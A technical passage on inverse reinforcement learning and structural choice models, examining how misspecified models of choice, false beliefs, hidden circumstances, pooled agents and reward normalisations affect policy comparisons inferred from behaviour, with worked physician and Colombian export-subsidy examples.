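The right-hand side is the latent reward plus a shaping term, so the correct pseudo-reward is $\log\pi_0 + L - U$. A soft-optimal agent has $U = L$, so $\log\pi_0$ needs no correction. For the agent considered earlier, which foresees its own mistakes and plans around them, $L - U$ is the entropy of its choices.

A third kind of agent makes errors now but plans as if it will choose perfectly from the next step on. This is another standard model in machine learning, which Skalse and Abate call *Boltzmann-rational*. The agent expects to get the value of the best action in each later state, so $L - U$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of its most frequent action. The correct pseudo-reward is therefore zero for that action and negative for the rest.

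Suppose the agent in the two-state example stays in $y$ 51% of the time instead of 50%. If it is Boltzmann-rational, staying in $y$ forever is better than moving to $x$ and staying there by $\log(0.51/0.49) = 0.040$. An observer who uses the plain pseudo-reward $\log\pi_0$ finds that moving is better by 0.410, because $\log\pi_0$ penalises the near-even split in $y$ at every step and the agent's reward does not.

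For planning, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong in more ways without causing errors. Skalse and Abate prove that it leads to the right optimal policies whenever the agent gives its truly best actions the highest probability, whatever the exact frequencies, provided that every action has some probability. An observer who trusts the agent's usual choices, but not the softmax formula, can therefore recommend the most frequent action in every state, though the result doesn't show how much this would gain. For ranking all policies, the Boltzmann-rational model also tolerates only a wrong temperature. Assuming a perfect optimiser is worse still, since no mistake is harmless under that model.

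### When a small mistake has a large effect

These results only distinguish rewards that are equivalent to the true one from those that are not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, and conclude that very mild mistakes in the model of choice can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their distance measure removes shaping terms and rescales both rewards to the same size. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies alike, and the maximum of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

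Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where choice probabilities vary smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can move the inferred reward by a distance close to 1. This matters less for value differences. They note that their proof relies on rewards that are close to zero. An agent that chooses A 51% of the time and one that chooses it 49% of the time have opposite preferences, and rescaling the rewards makes the two look as different as possible. Before rescaling, each agent's preference amounts to a difference in value of only 0.04.

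If every log-probability is wrong by at most $\delta$, the value difference between two policies is wrong by at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. A small error in the policy can therefore reverse a close comparison, but it can't make two equally good policies appear to differ greatly unless some probabilities are near zero or the discount factor is near 1.

The other theorems are about an agent that plans with a different discount factor or transition law from the one the observer assumes. However small the discrepancy, we can't guarantee that the distance is below one half, because the guarantee would have to hold for every possible reward, including those under which some states are vastly more valuable than others. For a particular agent, the error in a value difference is proportional to the discrepancy and to the differences in soft value, as we saw when the evaluator's discount factor changed.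 The error therefore shrinks as the discrepancy shrinks, but the observer can't tell how small the discrepancy must be for the error to be acceptable.

### False beliefs

The identity behind the pseudo-reward uses the transition law the agent believes in. If the agent believes $\hat P$ when the truth is $P$, then $\log\pi_0 = r^\dagger + \gamma\hat PV^\dagger - V^\dagger$, where $V^\dagger$ is the soft value the agent expects. The observer uses $P$, estimated from the observed transitions. This mismatch causes the same kind of error as a change in the environment, and the earlier correction applies with $P-\hat P$ in place of $P'-P$.

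Suppose that a recovery is worth 4 to the physician and that the pain and effort of an operation are worth $-2$. A drug cures 30% of patients and has no downside. The operation cures 90%, but the physician believes that it cures 60%. The physician therefore values the operation at $-2 + 4 \times 0.6 = 0.4$ and the drug at $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$, so the softmax rule gives the operation a probability of 31%. An observer infers from this probability that operating on everyone would be 0.8 worse than giving everyone the drug. In fact it would be 0.4 better, because the operation is worth $-2 + 4 \times 0.9 = 1.6$.

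A questionnaire about cure rates would expose the mistake here, but learning $\hat P$ isn't enough to correct the number, because the correction also depends on how much the physician values a recovery, which is part of the unknown $V^\dagger$. Knowing $\hat P$ does let the observer calculate how the policies compare in the world the physician imagines. It's debatable whether this counts as judging them from the physician's own point of view, but it isn't what a hospital wants to know before it changes a guideline.

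### Circumstances missing from the record

The shock model allows for private information only if it is drawn independently at each step. A rattle in an engine or a patient's frailty persists across steps, so the model does not account for it.

Suppose half of the patients on a ward are severely ill, and the physician can see which ones, but this information is not in the record. On each of two days, the physician operates on 90% of the severe cases still waiting and 10% of the mild ones. A patient's episode ends with the operation or at the end of the second day. We want to compare operating on everyone immediately with making everyone wait both days, ignoring discounting.

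An observer who knew the severity would score a day of waiting at $(\log 0.1 + \log 0.9)/2 = -1.204$ on average. Operating on the first day has the same score, so waiting for both days is worse by 1.204. An observer who doesn't know the severity finds that 50% of patients wait on the first day and 82% of those remaining wait on the second, because nine-tenths of the remaining patients are mild cases. The scores are now $\log 0.5 = -0.693$ for operating and $\log 0.5 + \log 0.82 = -0.892$ for waiting. Waiting seems to be worse by only 0.198 because the observer has judged its effect on severe patients from a group that contains few of them.

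An observer can sometimes detect from the record that the recorded state is incomplete. Under the assumed model, the agent's past choices affect its present choice only through the recorded state. If a physician's decision yesterday helps predict today's decision among patients with identical charts, something is missing from the charts. Arcidiacono and Miller extend estimation from choice probabilities to hidden differences of this kind, which may be permanent or change over time according to a Markov chain (a process whose next value depends only on its present one). In simulations, their estimates were accurate and quick to compute. An observer who has recovered the choice probabilities for each hidden state can use their logarithms as before, but only after assuming how many hidden states there are and how they change.

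An observer may also not know which options the agent had. Suppose a drug is in stock on half of all days, and a physician prescribes it 80% of the time when it is available. The drug then makes up 40% of the recorded prescriptions, so an observer who assumes it was always available concludes that the physician likes it less than the alternative. The observer estimates log-odds of −0.41 instead of 1.39. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for inferring rewards.

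### Several agents in one record

Hospital records usually cover many physicians. Suppose three in ten physicians operate on 99% of patients of a certain kind, and the rest operate on 25%. If each physician sees the same number of these patients, together they operate on 47.2% of them. An observer who treats the physicians as one agent then finds that never operating is better than always operating by 0.11.

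If we calculate the difference for each physician and then average, always operating is better by $0.3 \times 4.60 - 0.7 \times 1.10 = 0.61$. The committed minority has a strong preference and the majority a mild one. Pooling hides this because the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. (As before, adding up across people assumes a common temperature.)

Analysts can fit a separate policy for each physician if the records identify them and contain enough decisions by each. Otherwise, they commonly use a *finite mixture*, which assumes that the population consists of a few types and estimates each type's share and behaviour together. Arcidiacono and Miller (2007), in *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, brought this approach to methods based on choice probabilities. A finite mixture needs several decisions from the same person.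 If each physician appeared only once, the mixed population would produce the same data as a population of identical physicians who operate 47.2% of the time.

### The case for using a model anyway

Defenders of the method can point out that every evaluation from behaviour needs some model of choice. The planner argument supports this, since without an assumption about the planner, the same record supports a value difference of either sign. The claim that people usually pick what is best for them is also a model, and a less tolerant one of mistakes if it means that they always do. An analyst who refuses to write down a model is still likely to rely on one when interpreting the choices.

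I think this reply succeeds against anyone who proposes to learn values from behaviour without assumptions, but it doesn't show that the softmax rule is the right assumption. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human choice will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains, but they cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which more accurate models reduced the error. In practice, we need to know how much the answer would change under other plausible assumptions.

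Christensen and Connault partly answer this by keeping the rest of the economic model fixed and letting the distribution of shocks vary within a neighbourhood of the assumed one, defined by a statistical divergence such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They find the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest consistent with the observed choice probabilities and the Bellman equation. Searching over all distributions in the neighbourhood would normally be intractable, but for any given values of the model's parameters, they reduce the search to a convex optimisation problem with a small, fixed number of variables. As the neighbourhood grows, the range approaches what the data imply with no assumption about the distribution's shape, as long as the original distribution satisfies a condition on which shocks are possible.

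That widest range can be very large. If the agent picks A over B 80% of the time, and we know only that the difference between the shocks has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then A's reward could be almost 2 above B's or 0.5 below it. Both extremes are possible if the shocks favour A by 0.5 in four cases out of five and favour B by 2 in the rest. Requiring the distribution to be symmetric narrows the range to between zero and about 1.58, so A's reward can't be lower than B's. The Gumbel and normal figures from the earlier table, 0.76 and 0.84, are close together near the middle of that range, so comparing only those two would make the result look more secure than it is.

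The analyst has to choose how large a neighbourhood around the Gumbel distribution to consider, and this choice can't be based on the behaviour policy. A sensible alternative is to report how far the distribution would have to be from Gumbel to change which policy is preferred.

Varying the shocks doesn't address false beliefs, present bias or the agent's expectations about its own future choices. To address these, the analyst can write down other planners and repeat the calculation. The next table gives the resulting margin of always-stay over always-move, starting in $x$, for the two-state agent that stays 80% of the time in $x$ and 50% in $y$. Normal shocks are scaled to the same standard deviation as the Gumbel ones.

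| Assumed model of choice | Margin |
|---|---|
| Optimal response to normal shocks | 2.38 |
| Soft-optimal | 2.16 |
| Softmax errors, which the agent foresees | 2.03 |
| Softmax errors, which the agent doesn't foresee | 1.85 |
| Soft-optimal for the opposite of its reward | −2.16 |

The first four models are plausible descriptions of a competent but imperfect agent, and their margins are within 15% of the soft-optimal figure. This agreement has to be checked for each comparison. When the agent stayed in $y$ 51% of the time, the second and fourth models implied different answers about whether it should stay there.

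## Extra assumptions, extra data and bounds

When a setting changes, an observer who accepts the soft-optimal model still lacks the soft values, one number for each state. Raising all of them by the same amount adds a constant to every reward and leaves comparisons between policies alone, so only the differences between states matter. The two-state example has one such difference, $\Delta = V^\dagger(x) - V^\dagger(y)$. If "move" breaks down and leaves the agent where it is, the margin of always-stay over always-move, starting in $x$, is

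$$2.77 - \Delta.$$

The true $\Delta$ is 4, which gives the margin of $-1.23$ found earlier, but the agent's original behaviour fits any $\Delta$ at all. An assumption about the rewards can settle it, and so can a second record. Weaker assumptions confine it to a range. (None of this repairs a wrong model of choice, because every calculation below still starts from $\log\pi_0$ and takes the temperature as known.)

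### Fixing an average reward in each state

A normalisation supplies one known number per state. In the most familiar kind, the analyst assumes that the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, is known everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves a more general result. Choose a reference policy $\mu$ and a function $g$ of the state, and assume that

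$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r^\dagger(s,a) = g(s) \quad\text{in every state.}$$

Then exactly one bounded reward both produces $\pi_0$ and satisfies the assumption. To find it, solve the Bellman equation for $\mu$ with $\log\pi_0 - g$ as the reward,

$$q(s,a) = \log\pi_0(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_{b}\mu(b \mid s')\,q(s',b),$$

and set

$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\,q(s,b) + g(s).$$

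This works because any policy's value under the pseudo-reward is its value under the latent reward minus $V^\dagger$, the soft value of the starting state. By assumption, $\mu$ earns $g(s)$ on average in each state it visits, so its value under the latent reward is a discounted sum of known numbers. Subtracting its value under the pseudo-reward gives $V^\dagger$, which is the term $-\sum_b\mu(b \mid s)\,q(s,b)$ in the formula. The reward is then $\log\pi_0 + V^\dagger - \gamma PV^\dagger$.

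If $\mu$ puts all its weight on one action, that action is the *anchor* and $g$ is its reward. If $\mu$ spreads its weight evenly and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. An analyst may instead know the value $h(s)$ of following $\mu$ from each state. Then $g$ is $h$ minus the discounted average of $h$ at the next state under $\mu$.

Observed behaviour cannot rule out a normalisation, since some reward satisfies it whatever $\mu$ and $g$ are, but it can rule out stronger restrictions. Suppose the two-state agent's reward depends only on the state. The log-odds of staying would then come entirely from where the actions lead, so $0.5\Delta$ would have to equal $\log 4$ in $x$, and $-0.5\Delta$ would have to equal zero in $y$. No $\Delta$ does both, so this agent's reward must also depend on the action. Cao and colleagues give the general version of this test. When a state-only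 reward fits, and the actions differ enough in where they lead, that reward is unique up to a constant.

### What a wrong anchor does

Suppose the analyst assumes that moving has zero reward in both states. The always-move policy is then worth zero from either state. Under the pseudo-reward, it is worth $-2.608$ from $x$ and $-1.997$ from $y$, so the inferred soft values are 2.608 at $x$ and 1.997 at $y$, and $\Delta$ is 0.61.

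| State and action | Latent reward | Reward inferred from the wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, stay | 1.777 | 1.081 |
| $x$, move | 2.391 | 0 |
| $y$, stay | −0.693 | 0.305 |
| $y$, move | −2.693 | 0 |

The inferred reward reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly and gives the correct margin of 2.16 in the original setting. After "move" breaks down, the true margin is $-1.23$, but the inferred reward still puts always-stay ahead by 2.16 because it gives always-move zero at every step, wherever that policy ends up.

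The error came from assuming that moving has the same reward in $x$ as in $y$, when the real rewards differ by 5.08. Any number other than zero, applied to both states, would have given the same 2.16. If $g$ is wrong by $e(s)$, the inferred soft value of a state is wrong by the discounted total of $e$ that the reference policy would collect from there, and this error affects comparisons only if the total varies between states. To justify an anchor for comparing policies, people therefore need to argue that doing nothing is worth about the same in every state, rather than that it is worth about zero, as they often do. That is hard to believe when a physician does nothing for a mild case and then for a severe one.

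### Estimating a normalised reward

The theorem leads directly to a procedure that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls GenPQR ("generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward"). The analyst fits a classifier to get $\log\hat\pi$, estimates $q$ by fitted Q-evaluation, and applies the formula for $r$.

Its predecessor, DeepPQR, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2020, works only with an anchor action. It estimates the anchor action's long-run value from the transitions that follow it, then needs a further regression to get the other rewards. If the agent rarely takes the anchor action, the first step has little data. GenPQR can use every transition because its regression covers all actions at once.

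The experiments use DeepPQR's own simulated environment, in which the anchor's reward really is zero. Both methods start from the same estimate of the behaviour policy, and the errors are averages over 100 runs.

| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR squared error | GenPQR squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

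GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR grows with the number of actions and nearly disappears when the anchor is common and data are plentiful. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, only about 800 transitions involve the anchor, and DeepPQR's error rises above 4 while GenPQR's stays below 0.5. Even in the best case in the table, the correlation between the estimated and true rewards was 0.73 for both methods, so neither recovers the reward very precisely. These errors are purely statistical because the normalisation was true by construction. A false anchor would add an error that more data can't reduce.

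The choice of reference policy also affects precision. The error bound for GenPQR contains the square root of the largest ratio of $\mu(a \mid s)$ to $\pi_0(a \mid s)$. An anchor that the agent takes 1% of the time therefore makes the bound at least ten times as large as it would be with the agent's own policy as the reference. An analyst may have to choose between an anchor whose reward is easy to defend and one that appears often enough in the records.

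Van der Laan and colleagues extend their debiased estimator to quantities that depend on a normalised reward. They add a correction for errors in solving for that reward, but their confidence intervals are computed as if $g$ were known, so the intervals don't reflect uncertainty about whether the normalisation is right.

### A second dataset of outcomes

The function $g$ can be estimated, rather than assumed, from a separate dataset that records states and realised rewards, but no actions, for agents following the same behaviour policy. The average reward recorded in each state estimates the average reward under $\pi_0$, which gives a normalisation with $\mu = \pi_0$. This dataset supplies the rewards missing from the original data, which are still needed because they record the agents' choices.

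In the two-state example, such data would show average rewards of 1.90 in $x$ and $-1.69$ in $y$. Adding the discounted entropy of the agent's choices to the discounted total of these rewards gives the missing soft values, 4 in $x$ and zero in $y$.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests this in a simulation with 20 actions and 2,500 behaviour trajectories. Adding 5,000 outcome trajectories gave a squared error in the reward of 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with a correct anchor and no outcome data, and 2.253 for DeepPQR. Adding only 100 outcome trajectories gave no clear improvement over the anchor.

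In practice, it is hard to find an outcome that equals the agent's own reward on average, in the same units as $\log\pi_0$. A hospital has plenty of data on recoveries, but the recovery rate is the physician's reward only if the physician cares about nothing else, and even then someone has to specify how many units of reward a recovery is worth. Using a measure of what the hospital wants would mix the physician's choices with another party's goals.

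### Watching the same agent in a second environment

Another way to find $\Delta$ is to observe the agent again after "move" has broken down and the agent has adapted. Both actions in $x$ now lead back to $x$, so the future is the same either way and the log-odds of staying is the difference between the two immediate rewards. The agent stays 35.1% of the time, which is a log-odds of $-0.61$. Before the breakdown, the log-odds was 1.39, which also included the future's contribution, $0.5\Delta$. Subtracting gives $0.5\Delta = 2$, so $\Delta = 4$.

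In $y$, the share of staying rises from 50% to 88%. The log-odds goes from 0 to 2, which also gives $\Delta = 4$. The observer can compare the answers from the two states to check the model, which a record from one environment never allows. If the answers had differed, something in the model would have been wrong. Perhaps the agent's reward had changed, or the agent hadn't yet noticed that "move" no longer works.

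For the general case, use subscripts 1 and 2 for the two settings. The same reward must fit both records, so the expression for a reward in terms of policy and soft value must agree:

$$\{V_1 - \gamma_1P_1V_1\} - \{V_2 - \gamma_2P_2V_2\} = \log\pi_2 - \log\pi_1.$$

The observer can estimate the right-hand side for every state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown soft values. The equations always leave at least one degree of freedom, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that if the settings differ enough to leave only that one, then either no reward fits both records or the reward is identified up to a constant.

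Their condition is awkward to check as stated. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it holds exactly when the matrix of this linear system has rank $2n-1$, which a computer can verify from the transition laws and discount factors alone. The two settings can share a transition law if their discount factors differ and no function of the state, apart from a constant, has the same expected value at the next step under every action. The agent's choices could never affect such a function's expected next value, so changing the discount factor would reveal nothing about it.

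### Why a leftover constant is harmless

Adding $k$ to every reward adds $k/(1-\gamma')$ to the value of every policy, where $\gamma'$ is the evaluator's discount factor. This holds under any transition law, because the agent collects $k$ at every step wherever it is. So once two records have fixed the reward up to a constant, the observer can compare any two policies in any new environment and with any discount factor, provided that the discount factor is the same for both policies and both run forever.

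If one treatment ends an illness after two days and another after five, and rewards are summed only until recovery, the constant is added twice to one total and five times to the other, so the comparison depends on its value. Knowing the reward in a single state, for example that it is zero once the patient has recovered, removes the problem.

### How different the settings must be

A second environment that barely differs from the first may satisfy the rank condition and still be nearly useless. Suppose "move" fails one time in ten instead of every time. An error in the new log-odds of staying in $x$ then affects the estimate of $\Delta$ more than ten times as much. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the recovered reward depends on how strongly the linear system amplifies small errors (its conditioning). Rolland and colleagues show that estimated transition laws can make the rank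 look sufficient when it isn't, and give a margin that the estimated matrix must clear before an analyst can trust the result.

Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the observer has seen. Suppose the state includes the weather and the agent gets a bonus on sunny days whatever it does. The bonus doesn't affect behaviour in any environment, so no collection of records can reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. This ambiguity could arise in many practical problems, such as those involving weather, demand or prices, but it doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because the weather and the bonus are the same under every policy.

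The observer therefore does not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues find that two records are enough to predict behaviour in a third setting exactly when a record from that setting would add no information about the reward. This condition extends the shaping condition for a single record. When it holds, all the rewards that fit both records differ only by shaping terms for the third setting, so value differences there are identified too.

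Their simulations give the observer the agents' exact policies. One models a firm that invests in capital while its productivity fluctuates at random. With 400 states, the matrix would need a rank of 799, but two firms with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 gave a rank of only 552. The observer could still predict behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. In another simulation, an agent crossed a grid in changing winds, and observing it under four wind patterns was enough to predict its behaviour under any other.

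A known end date can help to identify the discount factor, and it can also partly replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the time-varying policy identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the final payoff is known and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

The main weakness of all these methods is that they assume the reward is the same in both records. This may be reasonable for one physician before and after an improvement in post-operative care. The agent must also have adapted to the change and kept the same temperature. The assumption is much harder to justify for two physicians in two hospitals, because if they want different things, the equations will treat the effect of their different aims as an effect of their different surroundings.

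### Pooling agents who want different things

A new environment can also send an agent to states where nobody has recorded its choices. For example, when a train line closes, commuters who have never taken a bus have to take one. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) fills such gaps with records from other agents, without assuming that all the agents have the same reward.

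They assume instead that a small number of patterns, shared by everyone, accounts for the differences in behaviour. For agent $i$ and a reference action $a_0$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a).$$

The functions $\phi_j$ are common to all the agents, and each agent has its own $k$ weights. One function might describe sensitivity to crowding and another sensitivity to fares. We can predict how a commuter would respond to a bus queue they have never faced if other commuters have faced it and their own choices in other situations reveal their weights.

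Pooling helps with coverage but doesn't identify the rewards. Tran and colleagues still need a normalisation, and they require the same known $\mu$ and $g$ to be correct for every agent. The agents must also share a transition law and be soft-optimal, and those who visit a given state must between them cover all $k$ directions of variation. For example, if only people who don't mind crowds use a station, the data can't show how someone who dislikes crowds would value it.

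Under these assumptions, and with the new transition law known, they bound the error in every policy's value for every agent at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and enough data, the error is at most a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{c_0\,(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{k\,\nu\,\log\{2(N+m)/\delta\}}{n}}.$$

$N$ is the number of agents, $m$ the number of state-action pairs, $n$ the number of records and $\gamma$ the discount factor in the new setting. $\nu$ is no larger than the largest share of the records that comes from one agent or one state. $c_0$ measures coverage of the shared patterns and is zero when coverage fails. The multiple depends on how strongly the normalisation formula amplifies errors along the policy's path. The policy values include the entropy bonus, but the bonus of a given policy is known and cancels from the error, so the bound also applies to values that count only reward.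 The error in the difference between two policies' values is at most the sum of their bounds.

The guarantee covers finite state spaces and a slower version of the method than the one used in the experiments. To avoid a separate calculation for each agent, the fast version applies the normalisation formula to the log-odds above instead of to $\log\pi_i$. The two differ by a function of the state that is generally not a shaping term. In the two-state example, with "stay" as both the reference action and the anchor, the fast version gives a margin of 1.85 in the original setting, where the correct margin is 2.16 and requires no normalisation. Tran and colleagues compared the two versions in their environments and found little or no difference in the recovered rewards.

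They tested transfer in a simulated recommender system whose users tire of topics they see too often. The new environments increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre. Their method earned the highest return relative to the best achievable throughout. For every additional 10% of time that users spent in situations missing from their own records, its return changed by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval $-3.2$ to 8.3), which is consistent with no change. The return from applying GenPQR to each user separately fell by 17.6 points.

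This is good evidence that pooling can fill gaps when the agents share a few patterns. However, the simulated users had rewards built from four hidden dimensions, which favours the method. The transfer test used only this environment because new dynamics in the other two didn't push agents far enough from familiar states. Tran and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real behaviour.

### Intervals instead of numbers

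An analyst who can't defend a normalisation may still be able to defend something weaker. Suppose that all the two-state agent's rewards in $x$ lie between 0 and 3, and all those in $y$ between $-3$ and 0. The rewards for moving are

$$r(x,\text{move}) = -1.609 + V^\dagger(x) - 0.5\,V^\dagger(y), \qquad r(y,\text{move}) = -0.693 + V^\dagger(y) - 0.5\,V^\dagger(x).$$

The first is at most 3 and the second at least $-3$, so they differ by at most 6. Subtracting gives $1.5\Delta - 0.916 \le 6$, or $\Delta \le 4.61$. For the lower bound on $\Delta$, the reward for staying in $y$ is at most zero, so $V^\dagger(y)$ is at most 1.386. Since the reward for moving from $x$ is at least zero, $\Delta$ is then at least 0.92. The margin after "move" breaks down, $2.77-\Delta$, therefore lies between $-1.84$ and 1.86. This interval contains the true margin and excludes the 2.16 obtained from the wrong anchor,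 but it also contains zero, so the analyst can't use it to determine which policy is better.

Restricting only the direction of the reward differences between states gives a one-sided bound. If each action's reward is at least as high in $x$ as in $y$, then $\Delta$ is at least 0.61 and the margin is at most 2.16. The anchor that gave moving the same reward in both states attains these bounds. If the reward for moving is at most $d$ higher in $x$ than in $y$, the margin is at least $2.16 - d/1.5$, so always-stay remains ahead if $d$ is below 3.24. An analyst can ask someone who knows the agent whether $d$ is below that threshold, which seems to me more useful than asking them to approve an anchor.

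Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, turn this into a general method. The rewards that fit the behaviour satisfy a set of linear equations. Restrictions such as "costs are not negative" or "profits rise with demand" add linear inequalities, and a computer searches the remaining rewards for the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest. If the quantity is the difference between two fixed policies, it is linear in the reward, so both searches are linear programmes, which are routine to solve. If the agent adapts to the change, the search must also satisfy the equations for its new behaviour, which are nonlinear but smooth enough for standard software. Every value between the smallest and largest is also possible if the quantity varies continuously with the reward, because one can move gradually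 from any permitted reward to any other through other permitted rewards.

Their first example is a simulated firm that enters and leaves a market, with a subsidy that cuts its entry cost by 20%. The true effect is a fall of 6.4 percentage points in the long-run share of time the firm spends in the market, because a firm that can return cheaply leaves more readily. If the analyst knows operating profits, sets the value of staying out to zero and assumes only that fixed and entry costs aren't negative, the effect lies between $-12.4$ points and zero. A second group of restrictions requires, among other things, that the entry cost be at least one period's profit and no more than the firm could expect to earn by staying forever. The interval then shrinks to between $-12.4$ and $-3.4$ points, so the effect must be negative.

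With the second group of restrictions, no reward with the commonly assumed scrap value of zero fits the firm's behaviour, even though these restrictions are much weaker than a full normalisation.

### Export subsidies in Colombia

Kalouptsidi and colleagues then re-examined a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout that compared three ways to subsidise exports by how much extra export revenue each peso of subsidy would bring in. The data cover 64 Colombian knitwear producers from 1981 to 1991. Das, Roberts and Tybout set scrap values to zero and concluded that subsidising revenue works best, followed by subsidising the fixed costs of exporting and then the cost of starting to export.

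The answer for the revenue subsidy is 15.1 pesos under any of the restrictions. The subsidy adds known amounts to the firms' payoffs, so their behaviour under it is identified, and its cost to the government depends only on observed revenues. The other two policies depend on unobserved costs.

| Restrictions, each row adding to the last | Fixed-cost subsidy | Entry-cost subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and entry costs are not negative | 11.6 to 17.1 | 6.1 to 13.2 |
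| Limits on profits and entry costs, as for the simulated firm | 11.7 to 13.3 | 7.9 to 12.9 |
| The scrap value is the same in all market conditions | 11.9 to 12.6 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

With the weakest restrictions, the intervals overlap so much that either of the subsidies other than the entry subsidy could be the best. In the second row, the revenue subsidy ranks first, but the order of the other two is still unknown. Only the last row reproduces the original ranking, so that ranking depends on the scrap value not varying with exchange rates and demand. If firms with poor export sales could recover more by leaving, an entry subsidy would encourage them to enter and leave while the stronger exporters stayed, and each peso of subsidy would bring in more revenue.

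The table also leaves out the sampling error in its estimated endpoints. Ordinary bootstrap methods (which resample the data at full size) can fail for endpoints found by constrained searches, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues repeat the calculation on many smaller samples of 16 firms each. Under all the restrictions together, the 90% confidence intervals are 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry-cost subsidy. The last assumption narrowed the estimated range for the entry-cost subsidy from 5 pesos to half a peso, but with 64 firms the confidence interval is still more than 8 pesos wide.
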